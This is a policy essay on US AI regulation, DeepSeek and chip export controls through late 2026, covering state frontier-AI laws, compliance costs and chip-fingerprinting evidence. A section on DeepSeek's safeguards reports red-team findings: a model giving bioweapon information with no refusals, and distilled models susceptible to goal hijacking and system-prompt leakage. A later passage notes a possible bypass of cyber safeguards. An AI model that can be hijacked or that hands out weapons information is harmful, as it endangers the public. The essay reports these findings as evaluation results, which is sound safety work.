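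The Senate removed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. Microsoft and Meta had made the provision a top priority, and Sacks had supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians, sponsored the amendment to remove it. Cantwell said that senators did not want to "run over good state consumer protection laws", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Senators had heard the argument about China and judged that it did not justify suspending such laws for a decade with no federal law to replace them.

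Andrew Langer, president of the Institute for Liberty, regretted the vote and did name DeepSeek. In *Congress Missed Chance to Keep America Ahead in AI*, published by RealClearPolicy, he wrote that the country needed "a light touch at home" and "a firm grip abroad". He cited DeepSeek mainly because its app could send Americans' data to the Chinese government. That is a reason to restrict the app, but it is irrelevant to whether Colorado's law slows American developers. He also blamed regulation for Europe's weak productivity growth since 2019, without considering other causes such as higher energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine.

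### The December 2025 order and the fights of 2026

Supporters tried again within months. In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption, a federal override of state AI laws, to the annual defense bill, and Trump backed the idea on social media, claiming that state regulation threatened an investment boom, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed preemption. Congressional leaders left it out of the bill. Josh Hawley, who had helped defeat the first attempt, was pleased, but told Fox News he agreed that Congress should create a single standard. He wanted it to begin with a ban on chatbots for minors. Many opponents of the moratorium also wanted federal rules, but stricter ones than its supporters had in mind.

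Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. He justified the order by citing the race with America's adversaries in general, not DeepSeek in particular. The order states that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (quoted in Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). But an executive order can't override a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress, as OpenAI had acknowledged in its submission.

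Congress had not passed such an act when Sacks spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He worried that the United States could lose the race "if we have 1,200 different AI laws in the states", Bove reported. Earlier speakers had used similar figures for proposed bills, not enacted laws. Sacks also blamed public attitudes, citing a survey in which 83% of people in China but only 39% of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. The reporter, not Sacks, brought up DeepSeek as an example of how quickly China was closing the gap.

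During 2026 the argument spread from state laws to federal control of the most advanced models. In June Sacks warned that restricting access to them could undercut Trump's own strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The administration's supporters in the technology industry disagreed over whether national security justified such limits. Also in June, Anthropic proposed a law that would let the government block the release of frontier models that failed independent safety tests.

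On July 16 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. Sacks wrote the next day that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centers and demands that federal agencies approve models before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He added that the rest of the world would not follow American rules.

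As evidence, K3 has the same strengths and weaknesses that R1 had 18 months earlier. It makes a short American lead more plausible, at least in one kind of programming. It can't show that approval rules shrank the lead, because the rules Sacks objected to were still proposals. His point about other countries is stronger. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights that month, and Axios noted that American regulators have no direct control over such a release. If Congress had required approval for American models of the same ability, a developer that was denied approval would have had to hold its model back while anyone could download K3.

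## The case for domestic oversight, and whether rules slow developers

R1 gave supporters of domestic AI rules arguments too. If capable models spread within months, some of them with weak safeguards, the government has more need to know what American developers are building and how they test it. A narrow lead also gives those developers a reason to test less. The warning that rules would make the United States lose the AI race to China is much weaker if China has rules of its own.

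### DeepSeek's safeguards

Anthropic tests whether a model will give out information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. In February 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model had done "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", with no blocks at all against producing such information. He did not think the models of the time were truly dangerous in this way, but he thought later ones might be by the end of 2025 or in 2026.

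This is better evidence of what the model would agree to do than of the harm it could cause. Amodei did not share the test questions or scores, and he runs a competitor. His account is also hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's own assessment that R1 is about as safe as GPT-4o, though the two companies may have tested different things.

Researchers at INSAIT, an institute at Sofia University in Bulgaria, published more detail. With the company LatticeFlow, they tested two of the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Meta's Llama 3.1 and a 14-billion-parameter model based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They used COMPL-AI, a set of 27 benchmarks meant to turn the EU's AI Act into technical checks.

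The two models scored lowest on cybersecurity of all the models tested. They were more prone than the original Llama and Qwen models to "goal hijacking", in which someone tricks a model into doing things it shouldn't, and to "prompt leakage", in which it reveals confidential information. They also scored below average on bias, and worse than the originals. They did well at avoiding toxic content, and better than the originals.

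The comparison with the original models is the most useful result because it suggests that the extra training on R1's answers caused the differences. That training seems to have weakened some safeguards and strengthened another. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so this weakness applies to such models in general as much as to DeepSeek's. INSAIT did not test the full R1, and COMPL-AI is based on its creators' interpretation of the law, not a regulator's. A leaked prompt is a problem for a bank's chatbot, but it is much less serious than the weapons that worried Amodei.

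American law can't add safeguards to weights that a Chinese company has already published, so some supporters of oversight treated R1 as a reason to prepare for AI's effects. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton, argued that the United States can't regain its dominance because the technology and expertise have already spread worldwide. She wanted the country to plan for the effects of existing AI, including how companies and governments use it to entrench their power. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *How to Respond to the Chinese AI Challenge* (2025) quotes her alongside Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden.

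Khan drew a lesson about competition. The big technology companies had long argued that the government must protect them if America was to stay ahead, but a Chinese rival had apparently challenged them "on the cheap". She compared them to Boeing, a national champion that the government had shielded and that declined after absorbing its last American rival in 1997. Antitrust cases against AT&T, IBM and Microsoft, by contrast, had helped make room for Silicon Valley. Her argument relies on DeepSeek's costs being remarkably low, which is doubtful if V3 was roughly on trend. Stronger antitrust enforcement also would not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

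### A narrow lead and the temptation to test less

Amodei told ChinaTalk he worried that if the United States and China were neck and neck, the economic and military value of AI would make it rational for both to keep developing it, unless someone produced very strong evidence of danger.

A single company faces the same pressure, because an extra month of testing uses up a quarter of a four-month lead but only a twelfth of a twelve-month lead.

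A law can remove much of this pressure among American companies. OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI would all have to follow it, so none of them could gain by testing less than the others. Amodei thought even the threat of a law helps, because a company that behaves much worse than its peers attracts regulators. Safety policies were voluntary when he spoke, and he thought some companies followed theirs better than others.

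No authority can bind both American and Chinese developers. Amodei doubted that Beijing would agree to much, though he thought a treaty worth having even if it made AI only 10% safer. Both sides of the domestic argument can therefore use a short lead as evidence. Opponents of rules can say that each month of delay now does more harm, and supporters can say that this makes companies less likely to delay voluntarily. Which argument is stronger depends on how much delay the rules cause and whether Chinese developers face delays as well.

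### China's rules for its own developers

Graylin and Rosenwasser say the "second fallacy" of American AI policy is the belief that the United States can't risk regulating AI because China won't. They grant that heavy-handed rules can freeze a fast-moving field and protect established companies, citing Europe as an example, though European companies also had less venture capital. But they argue that China has regulated AI for years, with rules on recommendation algorithms from 2021, synthetic media from 2022 and generative AI from 2023.

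Before a Chinese company offers a generative AI service to the public, it must pass a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Companies had completed this filing for more than 700 models by the end of 2025. They must display the filing number in their products and, since September 2025, label AI-generated content. The provider is responsible for its training data and the model's output, and the regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist it. On paper, this is a heavier burden than any American state imposes.

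Some of China's review resembles consumer protection elsewhere. California and the EU have also passed labeling rules, and China's safeguards for minors roughly match California's law on AI companions. But much of the review governs what a model may say. The 2023 measures require AI output to uphold "core socialist values", and the House Select Committee on the CCP found that DeepSeek's model censors its answers as Chinese law requires. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention these content controls only in passing. They describe no Chinese test of whether a model can help build weapons or escape its developer's control, the dangers that the American state laws address.

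Amodei's result suggests the same gap, since a company subject to these rules released a model that refused no requests about bioweapons. But the evidence is not conclusive, because he did not say whether he tested the filtered app or the weights alone.

The purpose of a review matters little to a comparison of burdens, because a month spent on political censorship delays a product as much as a month spent on safety tests. Graylin and Rosenwasser have good evidence, in more than 700 filings, that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. The number of filings doesn't show how long each review took, or how many models companies changed or abandoned because of it.

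The purpose of China's rules does matter when they claim that the United States never had to wait for China before being cautious, because "the reciprocity had already been there". A rule against criticizing the Communist Party cannot replace a test of a model's bioweapons knowledge. They also cite Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 as a sign that China is not rushing to build human-level AI. It could equally be a sign that Beijing is accepting weaker chips now to build its own industry and compete over the longer term.

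### What American law requires

After Trump revoked the federal reporting requirement in January 2025, frontier developers in the United States had almost no AI-specific duties. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to implement that requirement through quarterly reports, with 30 days to answer follow-up questions, but had not finalized it. General laws still applied. In May 2025, Thierer argued that new AI rules were unnecessary and listed consumer protection, civil rights, and product defects and recalls among the areas existing law already covered.

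Three states have since passed laws on the most powerful models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing a core template. They apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute and put most of the duties on "large" developers (those with more than about $500 million in annual revenue). Only California's law was in force by early December 2026.

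| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from January 2028 |
| Registration and fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

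In the framework, the company explains how it looks for and deals with catastrophic risks. The law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The model would have to contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

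When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. It can do this in a system card, the report companies already tend to publish with new models. About every three months, it must send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. It has 24 hours to tell the authorities about an incident that puts lives in imminent danger. It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* adds that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

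SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, but it doesn't set a safety standard that a model must meet or require the state to approve a release. A developer that has promised to hold a model back until certain safeguards are ready can now be fined for breaking that promise. It can also change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. How much the law could delay a model therefore depends largely on what the company has chosen to promise.

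Legislators had removed much of what the industry disliked. *SB 53 FAQs*, a supporter's guide to an earlier draft, describes annual audits, fines of up to $10 million and a revenue threshold of $100 million. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the concessions, which also included narrowing the incidents companies must report and exempting false statements made in good faith.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and pay part of the cost of a new oversight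 office. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

Illinois has a similar registration duty and is the only state to require audits. An outside auditor will check each year whether the company follows its own framework, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

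### What compliance costs

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, asked several leading language models to read the RAISE bill and estimate how long a frontier company would need to comply. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. He describes the first-year burden as roughly one full-time employee.

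That is a small expense for the companies concerned. At $395 an hour, the highest rate in Rinehart's earlier work on compliance (for a contract engineer), the estimated 2,810 hours would cost $1.1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of a company that only just counts as large. The estimate is for the bill as it stood in June 2025, which required third-party audits and had heavier fines, so complying with the amended law should take less time.

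Rinehart's method is shaky, as he partly admits. Rinehart (2025), *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, had already applied it to the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 for each company if it covered 15 of them. The first-year estimates were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. Estimates that differ fourfold are a poor basis for saying the official number was too low, though three industry groups also said it was. Official estimates have also been wrong. Federal auditors found in 2018 that one agency had underestimated the burden of its paperwork by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated it by more than 12 million hours.

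Scott Alexander, who supports AI safety rules, estimated their cost in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend about $20 million a year between them. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work and guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about a thousandth to the cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the figure closer to 1%. He thought later demands, such as audits, might add another 1%.

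In dollars, the supporter's estimate is far higher than the opponent's. Alexander's 1% of $25 billion is $250 million, more than 200 times the most that Rinehart's hours would cost. Rinehart counted hours of compliance work, while Alexander included the tests and the time lost to them. Alexander's percentage is low because he divided by a very large training budget. *SB 53 FAQs* cites an estimate that a training run just large enough for the law to cover would have cost about $70 million in mid-2024, and $25 million of testing would add more than a third to that. The same $25 million would be 5% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million. However, such a company would not need to reproduce the work of two research organizations, because SB 53 lets it decide how to test.

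Alexander then calculated how a 2% increase in costs would affect America's lead over China. By his estimate America has ten times as much computing power, so it could train models 9.8 times as large as China's instead of ten times. If methods improve fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, losing 2% of compute sets a developer back by about five days (log 1.02 ÷ log 4 = 0.014 years). Even if the increase in costs were five times as large, the loss would be less than a month. However, the calculation only counts delay caused by higher costs. A rule that made a company wait 30 days before a release would delay the release by 30 days even if complying cost almost nothing.

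European figures for large models are in the same range. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model under the strictest draft of the Act. The group made the estimate before any company had had to comply, and used it to argue for stricter rules.

The added cost is lower still if companies were already doing most of what the laws require. California's legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks, though not all of them reported consistently. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* found precedents in at least five companies' documents for most of the safety measures in the EU's code, which sets out how developers can comply with the Act. A written policy is weak evidence of how much a company spends on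 following it, but a company that has such a policy will find it harder to argue that a legal duty to do the same thing is crippling.

In August 2025, after Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had agreed to follow the EU code, the sponsors of the RAISE Act said this disproved the claim that leading developers could not live with such rules (New York State Senate, *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, 2025). The companies' agreement does suggest that the rules are feasible, but it is weaker evidence that they impose little burden, because the code, unlike the Act, is voluntary.

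### American releases since January 2026

American companies kept releasing stronger models after SB 53 took effect, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This is enough to reject the idea that such a law stops development or slows it noticeably.

This evidence can't rule out a small effect. By early December SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and a 1% slowdown over that time comes to about three days, which nobody could detect from release dates. Comparing 2026 with 2025 wouldn't help much either, because companies also had more chips and better methods in 2026. Without knowing how fast they would have moved if there had been no law, one can say only that any slowdown was small compared with everything that sped them up. SB 53 also mostly made existing habits compulsory, so a smooth first year under it is weak evidence of what would happen if the government had to approve each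 model.

The clearest interruption of the year came on June 12, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a possible way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality in real time. The department had reversed its ban on Fable 5 by July 1. Opponents of regulation can fairly cite this as proof that officials with wide discretion can take a product off the market overnight. But the order relied on the department's power over exports and had nothing to do with frameworks, incident reports or audits.

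Ten days earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary 30-day review of new models' cyber abilities before release. The review would shorten the United States' lead by at most a month, and most companies could probably use some of that time for their own final tests.

### Smaller companies and rules still to come

The best reply to all this is that the burden comes from other laws rather than frontier laws. In his May 2025 testimony, Thierer asked Congress to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage facing hundreds of different definitions, compliance duties and liability threats. He warned of a "Sacramento Effect", in which state and European rules squeeze American companies from both sides. He could also quote Democrats such as Ned Lamont, the governor of Connecticut, who had said he worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations".

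Alexander, who supports the frontier laws, agrees with much of this. His example is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, under which a school, hospital or business that uses AI for important decisions has to assess the system every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. He expects some small organizations to avoid AI altogether as a result. He also thinks China's best chance is to put AI to use faster than America does, so he considers such rules a bigger threat to the American position than any safety test at OpenAI.

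Official estimates support the difference in scale. California's privacy rules require some businesses to do risk assessments, including when they use automated systems for important decisions. The state's economists expected an assessment to take 120 hours in the first year and cost a business about $6,800. If all 52,326 businesses covered by the privacy law had to do one, the total would be 6.3 million hours, over a thousand times the 5,000 hours that the Commerce Department expected its reporting rule for frontier developers to take.

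Other proposals would cost each company more. In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) again used language models to estimate that a bill on automated decisions, then before the legislature, would cost a firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. He noted that the state's water board had warned that the bill might cover Excel workbooks. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites cost estimates for the EU's AI Act of up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17% of development costs.

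None of these figures counts against the frontier laws, which largely exempt small companies. A developer that trains a model above the compute threshold but earns less than $500 million must still report serious incidents. However, the report it publishes at release needs little more than the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. *SB 53 FAQs* calls the patchwork a "legitimate worry" but argues that a company that meets one state's frontier law has little more to do to meet another's. The shared template supports this, because a developer can adopt the 72-hour deadline everywhere and write one framework for all three states, though it must still register twice and pay two sets of fees.

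The burden of future rules is harder to judge. New York's financial regulator, which will run the state's oversight office, has broad power to write further rules, a power California did not give its own agency. Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois law. Other governments are considering audits too. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would license organizations to perform them, and a Virginia law that tells officials to study the idea. If a company can't release a model until an audit is finished, the delay could matter more than the auditor's fee. Illinois asks for a yearly audit that isn't tied to any release.

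## Whether chip controls have limited DeepSeek since 2025

DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had sold legally under the first version of the rules, so its performance could not show whether chip controls work. The company's later models are a better test. Supporters of the controls expected the American lead to grow as American data centers installed Nvidia's new Blackwell chips and Chinese chip stockpiles aged. Critics expected Chinese developers to keep up regardless, or to switch to Chinese chips.

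### Chip policy from April 2025 to December 2026

Washington changed the rules several times during this period. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a license for the H20, which in practice stopped its sale. A few months later the Trump administration let Nvidia sell it again. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reported that China had cut off supplies of rare earth minerals and magnets, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said chip sales had to resume before China would restart them. China then showed little public interest in the H20. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis, which published that article, suspected that this was a tactic to win approval for a stronger Blackwell chip.

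The administration approved case-by-case sales of the H200 in December 2025 and granted licenses in May 2026. By then Beijing was urging companies to buy Chinese chips. H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), and Nvidia later stopped shipping the chip there. Blackwell chips needed a license throughout, and nobody has reported one for a Chinese buyer.

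Policy tightened sharply in November 2026, after the press reported a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive at Megaspeed. The US government suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of helping China obtain restricted chips. Lawmakers from both parties called for new limits, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

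On November 16, the administration issued a rule requiring exporters to get a license to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil (McGuire 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Chinese companies may no longer rent large numbers of chips they are not allowed to buy. The rule also restored limits intended to stop Chinese shell companies from ordering AI chips from TSMC and Samsung. Huawei had obtained its large stock of dies through such orders.

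Congress was considering four bills at the same time.

| Bill | Main effect | Status on December 5, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | Leaders agreed to add it to the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires companies to track exported AI chips | Leaders agreed to add it to the defense bill |
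| MATCH Act | Presses allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, with 150 days to align their rules | Leaders agreed to add it to the defense bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad | Not one of the three, but the AI Overwatch Act has similar language |

Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, first signaled his support on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, and McGuire thought it would probably pass this one, with the three measures included, by the end of the year. Congress had not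 passed the bill as of December 5.

The bills had support before the scandal. A House committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March, and Senator Jim Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Roll Call reported that a trade group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google argued that tracking would make foreign customers distrust American products.

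These November and December measures could not have affected a model DeepSeek had already released. Their popularity is also weak evidence of how well the earlier controls worked, because members of Congress were reacting largely to allegations of smuggling and espionage.

### The long wait after R1

DeepSeek released V2 and V3 in 2024, but V4 did not appear until April 24, 2026, sixteen months after V3. In between, the company released updates to existing models, such as R1-0528 and V3.1. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote in SemiAnalysis that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. They added that DeepSeek still served most users on Western hardware.

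This is some of the best evidence that the controls slowed DeepSeek down. A company that could buy as many Nvidia chips as it wanted would have had little commercial reason to train a major model on unfamiliar hardware. But Beijing may have given DeepSeek a political reason. SemiAnalysis has since described "external and internal pressure" on the company to help build a fully Chinese system of chips and software. If officials pushed DeepSeek toward Huawei, Chinese industrial policy caused part of the delay, and the United States could not have prevented that part by selling more chips. DeepSeek has also not confirmed the account. The sixteen months may have had other causes too, since the company might have needed more research before it had a model good enough to release as V4.

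V4 came in two main sizes, Flash and Pro. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3. DeepSeek said it had optimized V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training. Cunningham (2026) points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" can mean anything from months of pre-training to a short round of final fine-tuning, and Huawei did not specify which stage had used its chips. American officials alleged that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips, but they published no technical evidence.

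### Traces of Blackwell in V4

Will DePue published such evidence on November 12, 2026, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. He used only the weights that the companies had released.

Before training starts, a developer fills the network with random numbers. Software generates them from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The chip's processor cores share this work, so the number of cores affects where each number ends up in the network, just as the number of players affects which cards each one gets from a shuffled deck. Training then changes the numbers without entirely erasing the original pattern.

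DePue recovered traces of the starting numbers from each model and searched for a seed and a chip layout that would reproduce them. Nvidia's H800, H100 SXM and H200 leave the same pattern, so this method can identify the Hopper generation but not the particular chip. It can distinguish Hopper from Blackwell, whose B200 and B300 chips have 148 cores and whose GB200 and GB300 chips have 152.

Six models matched Blackwell:

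| Company | Model | Released | Closest match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | April 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | M3 | June 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |

The two Kimi models start from the same seed and may be versions of one model, so the findings about them are not quite independent. Earlier models from all four companies, including DeepSeek's V3, matched Hopper, as did the newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent and several others.

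DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations, so some were bound to match well by chance. The best accidental match was expected to be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above random variation, too far for chance to be a plausible explanation. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and DePue used Blackwell chips to reproduce the traces found in V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

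The pattern identifies the chip that generated the model's starting numbers, a step that takes very little of the total computing. DeepSeek could in principle have done this on a few Blackwell chips and trained the model on another kind of chip, so DePue writes that the result "supports, without proving" the inference that DeepSeek trained the model on Blackwell chips. The 24 known cases strengthen that inference because they suggest that developers normally start a model on the kind of chip they train it on. Specially configured AMD chips could leave a similar pattern, but DePue ruled them out for V4-Flash and considers them very unlikely for the other five models. The United States also restricts the export of those AMD chips to China.

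The weights also don't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwell chips in other countries until the November rule. The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 of them were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. DePue estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000. The main estimate is less than a tenth of the number planned for ByteDance, so DeepSeek would not have needed smuggled chips if it could rent part of a similar cluster abroad.

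Smuggling was also possible on a scale far beyond V4's needs. According to McGuire, Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, then raised billions of dollars and spent it on AI chips. Its suppliers needed no license because on paper it was a Singapore company. Huang testified that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and he did not say how many chips it had received when senators asked. McGuire names Alibaba as Megaspeed's main early customer but does not connect its chips to DeepSeek.

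V4-Pro's cluster would have cost $140 million to $175 million at about $70,000 per chip, the price implied by ByteDance's deal. That is well below the $1 billion of trade that Amodei thought a buyer could hide. His argument for controls concerned much larger purchases, so V4 does not test it. But if a few thousand chips are still enough for a strong model, the controls can't keep such models out of China unless officials find nearly every leak.

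DePue's finding fits the view that the controls failed, since DeepSeek apparently used chips that the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell in China. It fits the case for tighter controls equally well, because supporters had been asking for limits on renting chips since early 2025 and the government imposed them only after V4 was out. The finding is harder to reconcile with the claims that the controls on Blackwell were already working in early 2026 and that Chinese developers had stayed close to the frontier with inferior chips.

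### The move to Huawei

DeepSeek has made the most progress with Huawei chips in inference. In the leaked transcript of his 2026 investor meeting, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Cunningham estimated that the developers and businesses that pay to use DeepSeek's models need 3 trillion to 10 trillion tokens a day, excluding the free chat app. He put the chips' realistic capacity at 11 trillion to 17 trillion tokens a day if most requests went to the smaller V4-Flash. DeepSeek could therefore plausibly serve these customers entirely on Huawei chips.

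On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run models on Ascend chips. It said its own operations had proved that the chips could provide high-quality service, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The release gives other Chinese companies tested code for running models on Ascend chips.

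Training on Ascend chips has gone more slowly. In June 2026 a team that included Huawei completed post-training of V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Post-training teaches a finished base model to follow instructions and do particular tasks. The team updated all of the model's parameters, according to a Shenzhen government post described in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). The post listed research institutes and a university as Huawei's partners, but not DeepSeek. The project shows that the chips can be used to post-train a very large model, but not that DeepSeek relied on them for the version it released.

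Pre-training is harder because it requires more arithmetic and thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so one slow machine can hold up all the others. Cunningham estimates that an Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascend chips in inference and eight to ten in training a frontier model. At the training ratio, repeating V4-Pro's run in the same time would take 16,000 to 25,000 Ascend chips. DeepSeek's reported allocation would barely cover that, leaving no chips to serve its users.

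Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, appears to have pre-trained a model without Nvidia chips. It said that it had trained LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham judged the claim technically feasible and estimated that the final run took about 33 days. DePue found no trace of Nvidia chips in the released weights. Meituan has shown that a very large training run can be completed on Chinese chips, but not yet that they can produce a leading model, because LongCat-2.0 performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight product.

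DeepSeek intends to use Huawei's newer Ascend 950 as the main chip for training V5, possibly in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the report to a Chinese financial newspaper citing industry sources. Liang had told investors that he expected the first training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. DeepSeek is reportedly also helping to shape the design of Huawei's future chips (Hess, 2026, *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*).

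In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) write that the two companies need each other because Huawei has no leading AI developer of its own to prove its chips on and DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released versions of six of its software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. The tools handle jobs such as fast matrix multiplication and moving data between the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, the kind of low-level engineering that made V3 efficient on Nvidia hardware. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028 or even 2027.

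DeepSeek, one of the best engineering teams in China, is now improving Huawei's software and giving the results away. Nvidia had warned that this would happen, and it is the strongest evidence for the claim that the controls backfired. The controls may not be the only cause, since Beijing was still steering companies toward Chinese chips when Washington offered them the H200. But DeepSeek would have had much less reason to put its engineers to work on Huawei's Ascend chips if it could have bought Blackwell chips freely.

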